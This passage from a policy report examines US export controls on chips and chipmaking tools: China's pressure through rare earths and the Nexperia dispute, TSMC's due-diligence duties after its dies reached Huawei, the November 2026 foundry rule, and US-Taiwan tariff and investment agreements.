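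Opponents reply that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before the controls. SMEE began work on DUV in 2002 under a state programme, and in 2015 the Made in China 2025 plan set a goal of domestic EUV, three years before Washington began pressing the Dutch. This shows that removing the controls wouldn't end China's efforts, but the controls may still have affected their pace. China started its recruitment drive for foreign chip experts in 2019, the year it lost access to EUV, and Huawei turned to building equipment after losing access to TSMC in 2020.

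There is also good evidence that export restrictions delayed China. People familiar with the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. TSMC started volume production at 7 nm in 2018, about four years before SMIC. By the time SMIC reached the density of TSMC's N6, TSMC had moved on to 2 nm. American Action Forum says Western controls during the Cold War similarly delayed the transfer of technology to rival countries but didn't prevent it.

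Both sides can be right, because export controls increase demand for Chinese machines while making them harder to build. For etching and deposition tools, where Chinese companies already had usable products, the extra demand seems to have outweighed the added difficulty. Being denied EUV machines for seven years has given China a strong incentive to build its own, but it has not produced a commercial one. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

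The immersion DUV controls look like the worst designed of the three. The long notice before they took effect gave China a reason to build its own machines and time to stockpile ASML's. SMIC is using such machines to make 7 nm chips, and Chinese engineers can take others apart to study them.

Easing the limits might help ASML less than it hopes. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), also in Global Times, cites industry observers who call substitution irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, ASML could regain some sales for a few years but not its old position. China's share of ASML's system sales had already fallen from 49 percent to 14 percent in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, so it now has less Chinese business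 to protect.

### China's pressure on American allies

China can also use its control of rare earths to punish countries that side with the United States. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, lasers and many other parts of chipmaking machines. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to American tariffs.

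In October 2025, China's commerce ministry announced rules that closely resembled the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would decide case by case whether to license materials for chips at 14 nm or below and for the equipment that makes them, categories that include the most important products of both TSMC and ASML.

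For the $150 million machine in the earlier de minimis example, the Chinese threshold would have been $150,000 of controlled content, compared with $37.5 million under the American 25 percent limit.

China suspended the October rules until November 2026 after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, but kept the April licensing requirements. It had already shown that it could use its control over key supplies to put pressure on companies that depended on supplies controlled by the United States.

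The Nexperia dispute began at almost the same time. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips for cars and other products. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the U.S. Entity List since December 2024. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, including Nexperia.

The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself the power to block major decisions at Nexperia. An Amsterdam court soon suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The Dutch government said it had acted because of serious management failings and the risk of losing technology, and denied that Washington was behind the decision. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have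 to leave for Nexperia to get an exemption.

China responded on 4 October by stopping Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company sent about 70 percent of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so carmakers around the world soon ran short of chips, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. By then, the United States had suspended its ownership rule for a year as part of the truce with China.

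People who make the cooperation argument usually compare the harm a company would suffer by defying Washington with the sales it loses by obeying. After these disputes, they also have to count Chinese retaliation, which can do much more damage than the lost sales. ASML can manage without a Chinese customer, but losing access to a material could delay its machines for every customer. Retaliation can also hurt other industries, so Dutch ministers deciding on a new limit for ASML now have to consider European carmakers, who gain nothing from the limit and may lobby against it.

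The Dutch government also learned how quickly U.S. policy can change. Whatever its motives for intervening at Nexperia, it was left in a dispute with China after the United States traded away the rule that had made the company's ownership an urgent issue. Allies that expect such reversals may ask for firmer promises before agreeing to the next American request.

China has reasons to use its leverage over rare earths carefully. According to the American Enterprise Institute, its chipmakers run several hundred ASML immersion machines, which need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. If China cut ASML off from rare earths, the Dutch government could stop that maintenance, and SMIC doesn't yet have enough Chinese machines to replace ASML's.

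## TSMC's duty to check its customers, 2024–2026

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but an intermediary later bought TSMC dies that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. The U.S. government responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to check who their customers are and what those customers' chips can do. It tightened the rule in November 2026, and within days TSMC reportedly suspended some advanced work for Chinese chip designers.

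### TSMC dies in a Huawei processor

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had sold such dies to a Chinese chip design company, which ordered them as if for its own products. The company then diverted them to Huawei, according to an August 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026).

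Moolenaar writes that Huawei got "millions" of dies this way, from wafers worth roughly $500 million. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis, and they fit together. If a 7 nm wafer costs about $10,000, then $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. About 80 dies of the Ascend's size (665 mm²) fit on each. The yield formula gives 51 percent working dies at the higher defect rate used earlier for TSMC, and 72 percent at the lower one:

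50,000 × 80 × 0.51 ≈ 2.0 million

50,000 × 80 × 0.72 ≈ 2.9 million

The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so Huawei could have made at least a million 910Cs. That is more than the 800,000 Ascend chips Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2025.

In October 2024, TSMC told both Washington and Taipei that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company, according to its next annual report. Li describes two separate reports to American regulators in *TSMC reports potential Huawei chip regulation breaches to US authorities*. TSMC also stopped shipping to the customer and, according to The Edge Singapore, cooperated when the authorities asked for documents. On 18 October, after the news site The Information wrote that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei, TSMC replied that it was a law-abiding company and would act promptly on any sign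 of trouble, the Taipei Times reported. Moolenaar adds that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

Nobody is known to have ordered TSMC to make those reports, but it had strong reasons to make them. TechInsights had the evidence, American regulators tend to be more lenient with companies that report themselves, and Taiwan has its own criminal penalties for some illegal exports.

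In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. U.S. law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, which would be $1 billion if the wafers were worth $500 million. In December 2025, Moolenaar's committee praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). In August 2026, almost two years after TSMC reported the case, Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential".

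Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits* (2025) quotes TSMC's defence from its annual report, that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who finally uses its chips. This is true of a phone chip that passes through several companies before reaching a shop. It is less convincing for the Huawei dies, because TSMC knew how large they were and how many wafers the customer had ordered, and it had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei before the cut-off.

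### Measuring an AI chip

American controls on AI chips depend mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its score is the same. BIS's main threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. BIS also controls data-centre chips that score as little as 1,600 if they achieve that performance in a small enough area. Chips for other uses, such as phones, are exempt below 4,800.

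A foundry can't easily work out this score itself. BIS acknowledges in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file. A foundry that believes a false specification can therefore unknowingly ship a restricted chip to China.

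In October 2023, BIS tried to help foundries by giving them a warning sign. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry was to investigate before shipping it, whatever the customer said about its performance.

The Huawei die would probably not have triggered that warning. Nvidia's A100, another 7 nm chip from TSMC, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², or about 66 million per square millimetre. At the same density, the Huawei die would have:

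665 × 66 million ≈ 44 billion transistors

Moolenaar describes the exports as unpackaged dies, which means they had no memory attached. Huawei could later add memory and combine two dies, which together had about 88 billion transistors. In January 2025, BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit, and that a customer could have another company package harmless-looking dies into a restricted product.

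### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. The rule starts from the assumption that an advanced chip is restricted. TSMC's check of an order goes roughly like this:

1. Is it a logic chip, meaning a processor and not memory, made at the 16/14 nm node or below? If so, TSMC must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip and needs an export licence, wherever in the world it is going.
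2. Is the designer "approved" or "authorised"? If so, TSMC can set the presumption aside and rely on the designer's own account of the chip's performance.
3. If not, will the finished package have fewer than 30 billion transistors, and will a trusted packaging company vouch for that? If so, TSMC can again set the presumption aside.
4. If the order fails all these tests, TSMC needs a licence.

BIS chose these tests because a foundry always knows which node it is using and can get the transistor count from the packaging company. It presented the rule partly as a response to companies' requests for clearer guidance. A clear test protects an honest foundry because it no longer has to guess whether a customer's specifications are true.

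The original list of approved chip designers has 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, and Google's parent, Alphabet. The Taiwanese companies on it are MediaTek and Realtek. A committee of U.S. agencies decides who else may join, after reviewing a company's export record, ownership and history of buying advanced chips. Companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, can't apply because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

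Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers lower risk. They must be based in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo, and agree to give TSMC information that TSMC passes on to BIS. Until 13 April 2026, any company that met these conditions qualified. Since then, a company must also have applied for approved status, and it loses its authorised status 180 days after applying, according to *BIS implements additional due diligence measures*, a legal guide to the rule.

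The transistor test applies to the finished package because several small dies can be combined into a large processor. BIS listed 24 packaging companies whose transistor counts a foundry can accept, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC itself. TSMC could therefore manufacture a Chinese company's chip, package it, count the transistors and approve the order without asking the U.S. government.

The Huawei die, at about 44 billion transistors, and the H100, at 80 billion, would both have failed this test. Phone chips generally pass, such as Xiaomi's XRING O1, which TSMC makes at 3 nm and which has 19 billion. The limits also loosen over time. 快科技's *管制再升级！台积电暂停中国大陆客户16nm以下芯片制造* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a limit of 35 billion from 2027 for some chips without high-bandwidth memory, with adjustments to follow.

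Every quarter, a foundry must send BIS a report on the AI chips it has made for authorised designers, listing each designer's name and address, each product's name, and the quantity sold. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about each of these customers, covering matters such as whether the company appears to be genuine, whether anyone in the deal is on a U.S. blacklist, whether the buyer seems to be overpaying, and whether the final destination is just a freight company. If an answer raises suspicion, the foundry must investigate before going ahead. BIS gave foundries this work because only a few of them can make such chips, while there are many more designers and packaging companies.

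### Was anyone enforcing it?

A few days before the foundry rule, BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with various exceptions. The foundry rule specified which chips TSMC should treat as AI chips, but relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for the worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a legal problem for the foundry rule.

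Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a letter of 17 July 2026 that this had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made it work. For example, if a Chinese company secretly controlled a chip designer in Malaysia, TSMC would presume under the foundry rule that the designer's chip was an AI chip. But that presumption would have no effect if AI chips going to Malaysia needed no licence.

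BIS had closed part of the gap on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, still needed licences for advanced chips anywhere in the world. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that BIS considered this requirement still in force because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance didn't settle how carefully a foundry had to check a customer with no apparent connection to China.

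In June, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to address foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that ordered custom chips from foundries, according to the Miami Herald. BIS published another set of answers on 17 June, again without mentioning the foundry rule. Warren noticed that the document's file name had begun with "fdd", for foundry due diligence, before BIS changed it, and she asked for every draft. She also cited a Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers.

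Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified in July that a chipmaker would violate U.S. controls by supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. It remained unclear whether TSMC had to look for signs that a customer was a front. In the Huawei case, the sale was already restricted, but nobody discovered the real buyer in time.

Moolenaar wrote to Kessler on 6 August, asking BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect, either by issuing guidance or by formally withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and giving the foundry rule its own licence requirement. Alper, reporting for Reuters, saw the letter as a sign of growing concern even among Republicans about the administration's more lenient approach. Neither Commerce nor TSMC responded to her.

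The letter is also some of the better evidence that TSMC cooperated. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule since it took effect. If so, TSMC kept checking or turning away orders for 15 months when it could have argued that the rule no longer had any force. It could have done this out of caution as easily as goodwill, because it already faced a possible $1 billion penalty and BIS could have begun enforcing the rule at any time. The committee may also have had no way of knowing about violations, and Moolenaar asked BIS in the same letter whether it had found any.

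### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS settled much of the dispute with a new rule that took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually credit their own regulations to others, so the wording suggests that the decision to tighten controls came from outside the Commerce Department.

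According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule makes four main changes:

- It restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over the internet.
- It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is American.
- It leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to set aside the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted.
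- It formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, puts the data-centre limit at a combined TPP of 12 million, using the same performance score as the chip controls. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to the roughly 1,000 chips at which Aguirre would require remote permission. BIS now regulates access to computing on nearly that scale, though only for customers based in certain countries.

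The third change affects TSMC most. Approved and authorised designers keep their status. For other designers, the ways to set aside the presumption now depend on where they or their ultimate parents are based. The rule's summary describes the affected designers as those in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips, which include China. TSMC can no longer clear these customers' designs by checking computing power and other technical details itself, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

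The table compares how the two versions of the rule treat some possible orders at TSMC:

| Order | From January 2025 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip from Nvidia | TSMC relies on Nvidia's description | No change |
| AI chip from an authorised German start-up | TSMC relies on the start-up's description and reports the sales to BIS | No change |
| 3 nm phone chip from a Chinese designer, with 19 billion transistors | TSMC can clear it by transistor count | Needs a licence unless an exception applies |
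| 7 nm AI die from a Chinese designer, with 44 billion transistors | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| 28 nm chip from a Chinese designer, without high-bandwidth memory | No presumption | No presumption |

The rule also affects designers outside China. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the United States has sharply cut back the "fast track" through approved packaging companies, which foundries had used to process orders from designers in third countries. The change is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies abroad, but it could also hurt Samsung's foundry and the Korean packaging firms that work with it.

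### TSMC halts Chinese orders

The same week, TSMC gave instructions to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained an American licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried on 20 November. Chinese designers could generally still use the 28 nm and 40 nm processes, as long as their chips used neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. TSMC declined to discuss the report but said it would comply with the new rules "as applicable".

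Before the change, some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process, according to another Reuters source. Reuters couldn't verify how those orders had worked. The orders may have been for chips below the performance limits, which TSMC could lawfully make. Losing access to TSMC would leave those companies competing with Huawei for SMIC's scarce 7 nm capacity.

TSMC also told its staff to look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which companies package their chips, and which shipping routes the chips take. The checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Much of this follows from the rule, which requires foreign foundries to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership of their customers. The condition on packaging for 28 nm chips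 may go a little further than the rule, since the presumption stops at 16 nm.

Samsung also paused some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026). Because two rival foundries in different countries stopped similar orders in the same week, American law is a better explanation than TSMC's own attitude. Faisal also cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put some non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked whether it could lawfully supply them. One would expect such cautious compliance from a company still under threat of a large fine.

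The cost to TSMC is hard to estimate. Chinese customers provided about $11 billion of its revenue in 2025. At 2025 levels, it would lose less than that each year, because it keeps the orders for older chips. It can easily resell 3 nm wafers, which are in short supply. It may have more trouble filling its 16 nm and 7 nm lines, because the customers who want more capacity mostly want it at newer nodes.

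### Phone and car chips

The new rule has drawn complaints for applying to chips that have little to do with AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that it covers 16 nm and 14 nm processes that are about ten years old and threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. Faisal reports that BIS dropped an exemption that had let chipmakers argue that a chip was outside the controls because it was for a non-AI product such as a phone.

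These critics have a strong case about the chips themselves. Phone processors score far below the limit for AI chips, and the old transistor test would have cleared most of them. BIS is concerned that TSMC has to trust what others tell it. A customer can lie about a chip's purpose, and dies can go to a packaging company other than the one named in the order. A rule based on the node and the designer's nationality is harder to cheat, but it restricts many harmless chips.

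If BIS quickly approves licences for phone and car chips, the main harm from the rule will be delay and paperwork. If it doesn't, Chinese companies will have to redesign their products for older processes or turn to SMIC, which would give SMIC more orders and more practice. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have "major implications for a broad set of industries". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

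### Which customers TSMC reports on

In 2020, TSMC had to refuse one buyer it knew well. It now investigates its customers' shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes for the U.S. government, and reports its sales to some customers. This is the closest arrangement now in force to the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed.

This record is weak evidence that TSMC would willingly help set up such a registry. The law imposes the duty, which followed a failure in TSMC's own checks, and the company has been under investigation the whole time. TSMC's report to the authorities in 2024 and its apparent compliance during the 2026 dispute suggest that it would rather be too careful than act too late, but both also served its interests, since it depends on American customers and tools. The record is more encouraging for the cooperation argument, which requires only a credible threat.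 TSMC has accepted steadily more intrusive duties since 2020, and there is no public sign that it has refused any.

But those duties apply mainly to TSMC's smaller and riskier customers. TSMC doesn't have to include approved designers in its quarterly reports, and the approved list includes Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom, which design most of the world's AI chips. BIS can impose reporting on an approved designer that raises security concerns, but a registry of AI computing would need those figures routinely, from the customers TSMC would lose the most by upsetting.

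## Taiwan's agreements with the United States, 2025–2026

The U.S. government has mostly regulated TSMC through U.S. export rules, which don't require Taiwan's consent. By 2025 it also wanted more chip factories in the United States and help from Taiwanese authorities in stopping smugglers, but export rules alone couldn't secure either. To get both, it offered Taiwan lower tariffs and threatened heavy tariffs on imported chips. TSMC has greatly expanded its plans for Arizona, and Taiwan has begun to tighten its export controls, but the main trade agreement had not entered into force by the end of May 2026.

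### The Arizona factories

The Arizona fab that TSMC announced in May 2020 was to be a $12 billion plant processing 20,000 wafers a month at 5 nm from 2024. The plans have grown several times since:

| Date | Planned spending | Planned fabs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 1 |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 2 |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 3 |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 6 |
| December 2026 | $265 billion | 6 to more than 10 |

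EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the latest figures. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that C. C. Wei announced another $100 billion at the groundbreaking on 4 December, and that TSMC and the U.S. government had not yet added it to their formal totals.

Only the first fab is making chips. It began volume production at 4 nm, a refinement of the 5 nm process, in late 2024. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits. TSMC planned to start installing equipment in the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. The second is due to produce 3 nm chips in volume in the second half of 2027, about five years after TSMC began doing so in Taiwan. GeekRadar's *TSMC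 breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the expanded campus may eventually use A14, the generation after 2 nm, but that the fifth fab has no public production date.

The first fab makes 100 million chips a year for Apple, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each is the size of the phone chip in the earlier yield example, a wafer gives about 608 working chips:

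100 million / 608 ≈ 164,000 wafers a year

That is about 1 percent of the wafers TSMC shipped in 2025, but more than the 143,000 that three million large AI chips would need, so a single American fab could in principle make a lot of AI processors. However, the newest ones need a 3 nm process, and all of them need advanced packaging. When TSMC made its first Nvidia Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to package chips in Arizona too, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

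It is hard to tell how willingly TSMC made these investments. The Biden administration awarded it up to $6.6 billion in grants, and American customers wanted chips made closer to home. In March 2025 Wei said customer demand had driven the expansion, but he had announced it at the White House alongside President Trump, who was threatening tariffs on chips.

TSMC's Arizona fabs give the U.S. government more direct authority over the company. Chips made there fall under U.S. export law without the foreign direct product rule, and the government can inspect the plants and demand their records under domestic law. A chip registry would be easier to enforce in Arizona than in Taiwan, but a registry limited to Arizona would miss most of TSMC's output for years.

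### The tariff on chips

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department began investigating chip imports under this law in April 2025. That August, Trump threatened a tariff of about 100 percent, with an exemption for companies that built in the United States.

The tariff that took effect in January 2026 was much milder, at 25 percent on a narrow range of AI processors. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, lists seven exempt uses, including repairs, research, consumer electronics and, most importantly, American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that importers paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units they brought into the country in the first half of 2026.

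If the government removed the data-centre exemption and imports stayed at that level, the tariff would come to:

25 percent × $143.2 billion ≈ $36 billion in six months

American importers would have to pay the tariff. They could ask TSMC for lower prices, but TSMC already has more orders than it can fill. Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. The association has an interest in a high figure because it represents companies that would pay the tariff. But the import data alone imply about $72 billion a year in duties.

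A broad chip tariff therefore has the same weakness as a threat to cut TSMC off from American tools, because much of the damage would fall on American AI companies. This may be why the administration has been slow to act. Commerce was due to report on the exemption by 1 July 2026 but had published nothing by late August. According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy on 2 September, under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs. Such a tariff would press TSMC to keep building in the United States without necessarily taxing the chips American data centres need.

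### The January investment deal

The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so they sign agreements through unofficial embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). On 15 January 2026, the two offices signed a memorandum on investment. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* gives its main terms:

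- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan will guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment.
- The United States will cap its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent.
- Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States will get duty-free quotas if Washington taxes their chips under Section 232.

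While a company is building, its quota is 2.5 times the capacity it plans to add. Once it finishes, the quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. Suppose TSMC builds a fab for 20,000 wafers a month:

| Stage | Made in the U.S. | Duty-free imports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| After completion | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The total stays the same, but by the end American fabs supply 40 percent of it. That share matches the Trump administration's goal, reported by the Stimson Center, of meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic production. If demand grew, TSMC would have to keep building fabs in the United States to avoid paying tariffs on the extra imports.

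Taiwan's other industries have benefited sooner than its chipmakers. NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* (2026) reports that Washington capped tariffs on Taiwanese car parts and wood products at 15 percent, backdated to 1 May. The car-parts industry employs about 71,000 people. Taiwan's government was in effect using investment by TSMC and other technology companies to win tariff relief for much smaller exporters.

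The chip quotas were still under negotiation in June. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun wanted the two sides to settle each company's quota before any broader chip tariff began, and said of the tariff's starting date, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

Meanwhile, the 15 percent cap, down from 20 percent, had lost much of its value. In February the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10 percent tariff under a different law. When that expired in July, his administration imposed a 10 percent tariff on certain Taiwanese products under Section 301, which covers unfair trade practices. This rate isn't final because it depends on a separate American investigation into alleged excess capacity in Taiwanese manufacturing, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's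 Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

### Export controls in the trade agreement

AIT and TECRO signed the broader AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* on 12 February. Most of it concerns ordinary trade, down to the names of cheeses, but Article 5.2 would require Taiwan to:

- align its export controls with American ones, particularly the foreign direct product rule on chips;
- adopt further measures to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing products from reaching "covered nations", which are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran;
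- change its laws so that it can control unlisted goods and intangible technology, such as know-how, on national security grounds;
- enforce all this with administrative and criminal penalties;
- consult Washington regularly about restricting deals with companies on the Entity List.

In QOSHE's *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal*, the Taiwanese law professor Ching-Fu Lin argues that chip controls had relied too heavily on one company, TSMC, to obey American law. The agreement would make both governments responsible for enforcement. This matters most for smaller companies and middlemen, who have less to lose in the United States than TSMC does. BIS can fine or blacklist them, but only Taiwanese authorities can search their offices and make arrests in Taiwan.

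The commitments favor the United States. It may end the agreement and restore the reciprocal tariff if Taiwan signs a new bilateral free trade agreement with China. It may also impose additional tariffs for economic or security reasons. It promises to consider Taiwan's security cooperation when granting tariff exceptions, but doesn't guarantee any. International Trade Insights (2026) notes that the agreement doesn't mention Section 232 tariffs, so Taiwan's hopes for its chip exports depend on the January memorandum and American fact sheets.

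Because Taiwan would be aligning with whatever export controls Washington has in force, the United States could tighten Taiwan's rules by changing its own. If it made a chip registry a condition of exporting AI chips, it could argue that Taiwan had to follow. Article 5.2 would not oblige Taiwan to help enforce a cap on how much computing American companies may use at home, because such a cap isn't an export control.

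The agreement takes effect only after both sides confirm that they have completed their internal procedures. In Taiwan, these include approval by the legislature, where opposition parties have a majority. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) calls this the greatest challenge facing the deal. *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* (Shu, 2026) reported in July that planned tariff changes for American cars were still stalled in legislative review.

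### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan started matching American controls before it signed any of these agreements. In June 2025, it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies needed a licence to send them listed goods. In January 2026, Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a joint statement with the United States, though Taiwan isn't a member.

In October 2026, Taiwan's government announced plans to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, linked the plan to a trade agreement with the United States, saying "we have made quite some commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade".

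TSMC's customer checks can't catch this kind of smuggling, because the chips are genuine Nvidia products diverted after a legitimate sale. QOSHE cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a Taiwanese national, with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, that sum buys about 67,000 chips, or two-thirds of Aguirre's limit for a single AI system. The planned fine is less than the price of one such server, so the prison sentence would be the main deterrent.

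Taiwan also restricts what TSMC may build abroad. A 2025 amendment to its industrial innovation law lets the government block overseas investments on national security grounds. Later that year, officials described an "N-2" policy, under which a company's foreign fabs must stay two generations behind its best process in Taiwan. When TSMC's Arizona fab starts making 3 nm chips in 2027, the company will have 2 nm in production in Taiwan and expects to have A16, an improved version of 2 nm. The Arizona fab will comply if officials count A16 as a separate generation, but otherwise it will be only one generation behind.

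Taiwan has also refused some American requests. In September 2025, Lutnick suggested that American fabs make half the chips the United States needs, and Cheng replied that her negotiators had never agreed to such a split. In February 2026, Taiwan called moving 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible". Such a move would exceed the administration's goal of meeting 40 percent of American demand domestically. If American demand accounted for 75 percent of TSMC's output, in line with its share of revenue, meeting 40 percent of that demand would take about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity.

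### Annual licences for Nanjing

TSMC's fab in Nanjing, which uses American equipment, gives Washington another source of leverage. Until the end of 2025, the plant had "validated end-user" status, an exemption that let suppliers ship it approved American tools and parts without a separate licence each time. BIS replaced the exemption with a one-year licence, as it did for Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China.

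Lee reports in *US approval of TSMC equipment exports to China reflects strategy shift* that the Nanjing fab mainly makes chips at 16 nm and older nodes and provides about 2.4 percent of TSMC's revenue. The new licence let the fab operate as before, but TSMC must now reapply every year, and BIS can refuse or add conditions without writing a new rule. Losing Nanjing would cost TSMC relatively little, so Washington's threat to refuse the licence is limited enough to be believable. The plant's 16 nm chips also fall within the node limit of the November 2026 foundry rule, so it may need permission to serve some of its Chinese customers as well as to buy spare parts.

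### The silicon shield

The phrase "silicon shield" dates from around 2000, when the journalist Craig Addison argued that the world's need for Taiwanese electronics would protect the island. The argument applies to China as well as the United States, since China would hesitate to attack a supplier it also needs.

The Stimson Center argues that deeper cooperation could strengthen the shield. As American companies invest more in AI, they rely more on Taiwan. The Arizona fabs also depend on TSMC's research and experienced engineers in Taiwan. TSMC's plans are consistent with this. In April 2025, Wei said that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond would be in Arizona once its $165 billion plan was complete, leaving most of the rest in Taiwan. The later expansions could raise Arizona's share.

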